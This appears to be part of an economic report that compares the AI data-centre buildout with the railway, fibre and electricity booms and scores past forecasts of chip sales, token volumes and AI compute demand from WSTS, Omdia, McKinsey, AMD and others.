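
All three buildouts relied heavily on outside money. The telecom companies and utilities borrowed it, while the railways raised most of theirs by selling shares. Investors paid for those shares in instalments, which let them commit to more than they could afford. *Railway Mania*, a summary of research on the episode, describes this as a form of leverage that made the boom worse. Until 2026, the large cloud companies paid for most of their chips from their own profits, which made them much safer than the fibre carriers. That difference is shrinking as Alphabet and others raise money from investors.

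The AI buildout is smaller relative to the economy than Britain's railway boom was. Railway investment in 1847 was 7.3 per cent of Britain's national output. The four largest cloud companies planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, a little over 2 per cent of American output, and some of that money goes abroad.

Long construction times also contributed, because they let companies commit to several years of projects before the first results came in. Parliament authorised the most miles of railway in 1846, spending peaked in 1847, and revenue per mile reached its lowest point only in 1848. Cloud companies can cut their orders for AI servers within months, but the chip and memory factories that supply them are more like railways and power stations.

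In each overshoot, the demand figures came from people with a financial interest in them. Promoters paid the traffic takers, an internet carrier was the source of the 100-day claim, and the utilities forecast their own sales. Most data on AI use also come from interested parties, including Google's token totals and SK Hynix's statement that customers want twice as much memory as it can make. AI demand is easier to check, however, because surveys, card payments and public marketplaces such as OpenRouter give outsiders some independent evidence, though each covers only part of the market.

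Prices are the best check on claims of demand, because sellers can't easily exaggerate them. In the fibre boom, carriers claimed a shortage while rents on their lines were collapsing. AI chips still rented for close to their highest price of the year in October 2026, before the late-November reports of unsold servers and falling rents. A few months of falling rents would make AI look much more like fibre, regardless of token counts.

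### How much AI resembles fibre

Matsuoka models his crash scenario on the telecom crash, which sceptics cite more than any other case. The two cases are most alike in the effect of efficiency gains. Better lasers let carriers meet new demand without laying more fibre, just as better models and software let AI companies meet new demand with fewer extra chips.

Between 1997 and 2001, demand for long-distance capacity grew about fourfold, while the capacity of one fibre grew about a hundredfold. By contrast, if AI use kept growing at the recent pace of Google's API, the number of AI chips needed would nearly double every year even if each chip's output also doubled every year. AI today is far from the conditions of the fibre glut, but only a few years of slower growth would bring it there.

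AI companies have also measured their growth, whereas the fibre carriers mostly relied on a rumour about traffic growth when they could have found the true rate. Matsuoka's current estimate that AI use grows 2 to 3 times a year conflicts with published rates of 4 to 7. That gap is much narrower than the one between 2 and 12.5 times a year for internet traffic, but it still makes a large difference when compounded over several years.

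An AI overshoot would leave less behind than the railway or fibre booms did. British railways were still running when revenue finally exceeded investors' hopes, and some of the pipes laid for fibre were later used. An accelerator is worth little after about six years, so demand that arrived a decade late would need new chips, though data-centre buildings and power connections would last longer. Even for railways, the historians Harford (2025) consulted for *Are bubbles good, actually?* were less sanguine about the popular defence that investors lost their money but Britain got its railways.

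### Why five cases are not a sample

These five cases are famous because something went badly wrong or the forecasts were embarrassing. People rarely remember the buildouts that forecasters got roughly right, so we can't estimate the chance that the AI buildout will overshoot from the fact that three of these five did.

Speculative buildouts in the same industries have sometimes paid off. Britain had an earlier railway boom in the 1830s, with investment comparable, relative to the economy, to about $2 trillion in the United States today. It was wildly speculative but still made money for investors, according to Odlyzko (2010) in *This time is different*. Its success encouraged the disastrous railway boom of the 1840s.

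Electricity forecasts were later too low. Around the turn of the century NERC admitted it had been underestimating demand, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Revamping forecasts, NERC concedes it underestimated demand*. By the 2010s forecasts were too high again. *Customers Pay When Big Utilities Make Big Errors In Electricity Forecasts* (2019), from the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, found that seven of the ten largest American utilities had overestimated demand by an average of 17 per cent over three years. The institute campaigns against monopoly utilities, so it had a reason to look for such errors, but forecasts were also too high in the 1970s.

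A fairer test would use projects whose forecasts were recorded in advance and that were not chosen for how they turned out. The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues came close to this in 2005 with 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Forecasts of rail passengers were too high in nine cases out of ten, by an average of 106 per cent. Half of the road forecasts missed by more than 20 per cent, but they showed no such strong tendency to be too high. Even with a good sample, a forecaster would have to decide whether an AI data centre is more like a railway or a road.

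## How forecasts of chip and AI compute demand have fared

Chip sales have a record of forecasts and outcomes like the one Flyvbjerg's team assembled for transport projects. WSTS publishes forecasts every spring and autumn, in booms and slumps, and later counts actual sales by the same definitions.

### WSTS's forecasts for 2026

WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market Continues Strong Growth Through 2026* (2025) forecast 2026 chip sales of $760.7 billion, 8.5 per cent above its estimate for 2025. WSTS has since raised that forecast four times.

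| Published | Total for 2026 | Memory | Logic | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 761 | 215 | 287 | 259 |
| December 2025 | 975 | 295 | 391 | 290 |
| June 2026 | 1,511 | 804 | 411 | 296 |
| August 2026 | 1,655 | about 925 | | |
| December 2026 | 1,803 | 1,023 | 465 | 315 |

The latest total is 1.85 times the December 2025 forecast and 2.4 times the first one. As the market analyst Bajarin (2026) points out in *In 2023-2024 We Weren’t Bullish Enough*, only an outcome can prove a forecast wrong, not a newer forecast. Evertiq's *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026* (2026) shows that WSTS's December 2025 forecast was too low, because sales had passed its full-year figure by the end of August. The December 2026 total still includes a forecast for the fourth quarter, so errors measured against it are provisional.

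WSTS produced its August figure by replacing its forecast for the second quarter with actual sales and keeping its old growth assumptions for later quarters, according to its *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026). That alone added $144 billion, yet WSTS called its spring forecast "largely confirmed". Although the August figure already included actual sales for the first half of the year, it implied second-half sales of $953 billion, about 13 per cent less than the $1,101 billion implied by the December forecast.

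### Memory prices account for most of the error

WSTS raised its forecast by $828 billion between December 2025 and December 2026, and memory accounts for $728 billion, or 88 per cent, of the increase. Logic chips, which include accelerators, account for $74 billion and everything else for $26 billion. Logic sales are on course to be 19 per cent higher than WSTS first forecast, and memory sales about 3.5 times as high as first forecast.

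WSTS forecast in December 2025 that memory sales would grow by 39 per cent in 2026. The number of bits sold has grown by about 22 per cent. If WSTS expected roughly that growth in bits, it expected the average price per bit to rise by about 14 per cent. The shortage has instead raised the price about 3.6-fold. A forecaster who predicted AI use, accelerator orders and gigabytes perfectly, but expected the same price as WSTS, would have missed memory sales by almost as much.

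Other forecasters made the same mistake. Omdia's *AI Drives Semiconductor Revenues Past 1 Trillion for the First Time* forecast that the whole market would grow by 30.7 per cent in 2026, and TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* forecast 26 per cent, in a quarter when DRAM contract prices nearly doubled. Gartner raised its 2026 forecast by $235 billion between April and August, and memory accounted for $204 billion of the increase.

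Memory has not always been the hardest part of the chip market to forecast. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast chip sales of $611 billion for the year, and actual sales were 3 per cent higher. Its forecast of 76.8 per cent growth in memory sales was close to the actual 79.3 per cent. Its forecast for logic, 10.7 per cent growth, was about half the actual rate, which accounts for nearly all of the underestimate in total sales.

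A forecast can also get the total right for the wrong reasons. In July 2026, Bajarin's firm, Creative Strategies, forecast chip sales of $1.79 trillion for the year, within 1 per cent of WSTS's December forecast. But it expected only $550–570 billion of that to come from DRAM and flash, little more than half of what WSTS now expects for memory. That left more than $1.2 trillion for everything else, against $780 billion in the WSTS forecast. The firm may count some products differently, but the totals match mostly by luck.

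### Omdia's turning point in 2026

In August 2024, the research firm Omdia (2024) estimated that sales of AI chips for data centres had grown from just under $10 billion in 2022 to $78 billion in 2024, and forecast that they would reach $151 billion in 2029. It expected the first rush of adoption to end soon, with a "distinct inflection point in 2026" after which growth would depend on demand for AI applications. Its reasons were that the largest models had not grown since January 2021, developers were turning to smaller ones, and models were becoming more efficient.

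A year later Omdia raised its estimate for 2024 to $123 billion, put 2025 at $207 billion and forecast $286 billion for 2030. The new forecast started from a much higher level but had slower growth, about 7 per cent a year instead of 14. Omdia still expected the slowdown to begin almost at once.

Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, up 110 per cent on a year earlier. That is 71 per cent of what Omdia had forecast for the entire market in all of 2029. At an annual rate it comes to $430 billion, nearly as much as WSTS expects for all the world's logic chips in 2026. Bajarin warns that Nvidia's figure overstates chip sales because it includes networking equipment and complete systems. But if only half of that revenue came from chips, Nvidia would still be selling $215 billion of AI chips a year, well above Omdia's figure for 2029.

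Omdia correctly predicted that models would become more efficient but underestimated how much usage would grow, partly because reasoning models and agents consume so many tokens.

### McKinsey's model of users and interactions

In 2024 the consultancy McKinsey published a model that resembles the chain in this report's first section. McKinsey's *Generative AI* estimates the computing that consumers will need in 2030 as:

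- operations = users × interactions per user × operations per interaction

The model treats an interaction as a series of prompts and separates simple interactions, such as drafting an email, from demanding ones. It estimates training demand separately, using the number of developers, training runs per developer and computing per run. The base scenario assumes that each smartphone user has ten simple interactions a day and that total interactions are about twice the number of online searches. The conservative scenario halves the number of interactions, and the accelerated one raises it by half.

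McKinsey assumes that business adoption reaches 90 per cent after 18 years in the base scenario, 28 in the conservative one and 13 in the accelerated one. It also assumes that firms will pay about a fifth of the value AI creates for them.

In McKinsey's base scenario, AI computing demand reaches 25 × 10³⁰ operations by 2030, about 70 per cent of them for consumers. Across its scenarios, AI would need 1.2 to 3.6 million of the most advanced logic wafers and 5 to 21 million DRAM wafers.

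It is too early to check the forecast for 2030, but its range for consumer use already looks too narrow. The accelerated scenario assumes three times as many interactions per user as the conservative one, while tokens per user appear to have at least tripled in a single year. The model varies the compute used per interaction, but it doesn't account for an agent that works through hundreds of steps after one request.

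McKinsey's forecast of total compute demand may hold up better. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so if McKinsey means operations per year, its base scenario needs about 800 million H100s running at full speed, or 2 billion at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Capacity would have to grow 2.6-fold a year to reach 2 billion by the end of 2030, which is slower than the recent rate of 3.4-fold.

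One reason may be that McKinsey limited its scenarios to what chip makers could plausibly build, and called larger ones unlikely because of the factories and energy they would need. This was sensible during a shortage, but it makes the model partly a forecast of supply, so its total is weak evidence that McKinsey's assumptions about users were right.

### Forecasts of tokens

The largest errors are in forecasts of token generation. In 2023 the consultancy Tirias Research forecast that the world would generate 20 trillion tokens a year by the end of 2024. It later estimated the actual number at 667 trillion, more than 33 times as many (Kindig, 2026, *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*). That estimate is plausible, since Litowitz and colleagues' figure of about 125 tokens per person per day in mid-2024 comes to roughly 365 trillion a year.

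The server maker Dell made an even larger revision. Its chief operating officer, Jeffery Clarke, said in October 2025 that the company had raised its forecast for 2028 from 1 quadrillion tokens to 57 quadrillion, and added, "I'm sure we're wrong."

Kindig, who runs an investment research firm, estimates that AI systems already process about 135 quadrillion tokens a year, more than both Dell's revised forecast and the 76.9 quadrillion that Tirias now expects in 2030. The comparison with Tirias may be unfair because Tirias appears to count only the tokens that models write, while most of the tokens they process are input. At Epoch AI's ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, 135 quadrillion tokens would include only about 15 quadrillion output tokens, a fifth of the new Tirias forecast.

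Goldman Sachs expects much slower growth than in the past two years. Kindig reports its May 2026 forecast as follows.

| Date | Tokens per month | Growth per year since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 1.7 quadrillion | |
| 2026 | 5.6 quadrillion | 3.3 times |
| 2028 | 47 quadrillion | 2.9 times |
| Mid-2030 | nearly 120 quadrillion | 1.6 times |

Goldman forecasts that token use will grow about 21-fold between 2026 and 2030, with agents accounting for more than 80 per cent of the 2030 total. Kindig argues that the forecast may be too low because the world already processes 11 quadrillion tokens a month, twice Goldman's starting figure. If so, token use would need to grow only 1.8 times a year to reach Goldman's 120 quadrillion by 2030, slightly less than the growth at which the buildout pays for itself in Matsuoka's model. But Goldman may be counting fewer kinds of tokens,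 which would leave its growth rates unaffected.

### AMD's estimates of its market

AMD, which competes with Nvidia in accelerators, has regularly published estimates of how large its market will become.

| Date of estimate | Size of the market | Year it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | More than $150 billion | 2027 |
| December 2023 | More than $400 billion | 2027 |
| October 2024 | $500 billion | 2028 |
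| November 2025 | $1 trillion | 2030 |
| September 2026 | $2 trillion | 2030 |

杨, in *AMD大涨6%！Helios超额订单回击算力需求见顶论*, reports the most recent forecast increase. AMD attributes it to inference, which it says became the main source of growth in AI computing over the past twelve months. AMD also nearly doubled its server CPU market estimate in three months. Wang (2026), in *AMD says server CPU market to hit US$220B by 2030*, reports that the earlier estimate was more than $120 billion and that agents explain the change.

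The first two estimates refer to the same year, as do the last two. The other target years differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining change comes from revised forecasts and how much from later target dates. The definition also widened in 2025, from accelerators to all data-centre chips. Still, AMD's estimate of December 2023 has held up far better than Omdia's of the following August, as Nvidia's data-centre revenue is already running at about $400 billion a year.

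AMD benefits when investors expect a large market, and its shares rose 5.9 per cent on the day it announced its $2 trillion estimate. The company justified raising the estimate by saying that Meta and two AI laboratories now expected to need more of its Helios racks than they had first agreed to buy, though customers often overstate their needs in a shortage. IDC (2026) forecast in April that all data-centre chips would bring in $843 billion in 2030, less than half of AMD's estimate.

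### Saturating curves against plain extrapolation

Omdia's numbers can be used to compare a forecast that has a turning point with a plain exponential. Its estimates for 2022 and 2024 imply growth of about 2.8 times a year, and the table extends that growth to later years.

| Year | Omdia's forecast of August 2024 | Growth of 2022–24 continued | Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Between $78 billion and $151 billion | $608 billion | $430 billion a year at the latest rate |
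| 2029 | $151 billion | $13 trillion | |

For 2026, the exponential was a better forecast than Omdia's. It was about 40 per cent above Nvidia's current rate, and the gap would be smaller if the last column included Google's and Amazon's own chips. Omdia's highest possible figure was about 65 per cent below Nvidia's rate. For 2029, however, the exponential gives a market seven times as large as all chip sales in 2026, so a sensible forecaster would stop using it long before then.

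The result was the opposite for user numbers. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 125 per cent in the year to February 2026. At that rate it would have had about 1.65 billion by early December, but it had 1.2 billion, and a forecast using a sigmoid curve, in which growth eventually slows, would have been closer.

Bajarin finds that forecasters also expected too many businesses to adopt AI and too little use by each. One survey of technology executives led forecasters to expect nearly universal use by the end of 2024, but later surveys found that only 30 per cent of firms had AI in production that year and 39 per cent in 2025. Spending still grew faster than forecast.

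So far, forecasts with a turning point have been less accurate than extrapolation for chip spending and more accurate for users, though the sample is small. Omdia relied on its analysts' judgement and did not fit a sigmoid to past sales, so its error is evidence against expecting a ceiling soon and only indirect evidence against sigmoids.

### Why a boom hides forecasts that are too high

Nearly all the forecasts scored here date from 2023 to 2026, when AI spending rose every year. In such a period, anyone who doubles the latest forecast will look skilful. This record can't show how often doubling would fail when spending falls.

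Underestimates also come to light sooner than overestimates. Omdia's forecast of $151 billion for 2029 looked too low by 2026, because sales had already passed it. If AMD's forecast of $2 trillion for 2030 is too high, nobody can be sure until 2030. The errors visible in December 2026 are therefore mostly underestimates, and they would be even if forecasters had overestimated the years ahead just as often.

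The people who collect these errors add to the selection bias. Kindig and Bajarin both publish research for investors and set out to show that forecasters had been too cautious. Kindig's examples are all underestimates. Bajarin's list is more balanced, since it includes the adoption surveys and a January 2024 forecast that overstated that year's chip sales by 2.3 per cent.

In June 2022, near the top of the previous boom, WSTS forecast chip sales of $680 billion for 2023. Actual sales were $527 billion, so the forecast was 29 per cent too high. WSTS missed both the downturn and the upturn, so its forecasts were not generally pessimistic.

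### A range for each link

A forecaster can't remove these errors but can state how large they might be. One way is to give each link in the chain a range, then run a simulation that picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the range for the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent confident of each of these changes over the next year:

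- the number of users is multiplied by between 1.1 and 1.5
- tokens per user are multiplied by between 1.5 and 4
- computing per token is multiplied by between 0.4 and 0.8

Multiplying the middle values gives a central forecast that AI will need 1.8 times as much capacity. The range around that forecast depends on whether the errors are related. The figures below assume lognormal distributions.

| How the errors are related | 80 per cent range for capacity needed |
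|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0 to 3.3 times |
| All too high or all too low together | 0.7 to 4.8 times |
| People use more tokens when each needs less computing (correlation of −0.5) | 1.1 to 2.8 times |

The rebound in the bottom row narrows the range, so a forecaster who ignores such links can overstate or understate the uncertainty.

The range matters most for orders. If capacity grew 3.4-fold last year, it has to grow at least 1.7-fold this year to keep orders from falling. A single forecast of 1.8-fold growth would suggest a slight rise in orders, but if the errors are independent, the chance of a fall is about 47 per cent. The calculation leaves out training, replacement and unmet demand from last year, which a full model would need to include.

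### Scoring ranges and comparing them with simple rules

The interval score is a standard way to score forecasts given as ranges. It starts with the width of the range and adds a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80 per cent range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the range missed, and lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave an 80 per cent range of $900 billion to $1.1 trillion for chip sales in 2026, and another gave $800 billion to $2 trillion. If sales come to $1.8 trillion, the first forecaster scores 200 + 10 × 700 = 7,200, in billions of dollars, and the second scores 1,200. If sales come to $1 trillion, the first scores 200 and the second still scores 1,200.

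A forecast should also be more accurate than a rule that needs no expertise. The table compares WSTS's spring forecasts with the rule that sales will grow at the same rate as the year before. Sales are in billions of dollars.

| Year | WSTS's spring forecast | Same growth as the year before | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 611 (3% too low) | 484 (23% too low) | 631 |
| 2025 | 701 (12% too low) | 755 (5% too low) | 796 |
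| 2026 | 1,511 (16% too low) | 1,004 (44% too low) | 1,803 (December forecast) |

WSTS did better than the rule in two years out of three, and in 2024 it correctly judged that the slump was over. Its members had an advantage because they already knew their first-quarter sales when they met in May. A harder test would apply the rule to the latest quarter instead of the previous year.

### Indicators named in advance

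Forecasters can also say beforehand what would change their minds. Matsuoka said his sign of a crash would be two quarters of slow token growth while the best models become cheaper. 杨 suggests watching quarterly growth in AMD's Helios shipments as the first test of its $2 trillion estimate.

The WSTS forecast for 2027 can be checked the same way. To reach $2.6 trillion, chip makers would have to sell an average of $650 billion a quarter, compared with the $583 billion that WSTS's figures imply for the end of 2026. If sales stay at $583 billion in the first two quarters of 2027, they will have to average $716 billion in the last two, 23 per cent more. The monthly sales figures will show by August 2027 whether an increase that large is needed. A memory maker deciding on a factory could set its own threshold now, before spending money makes bad news harder to accept.
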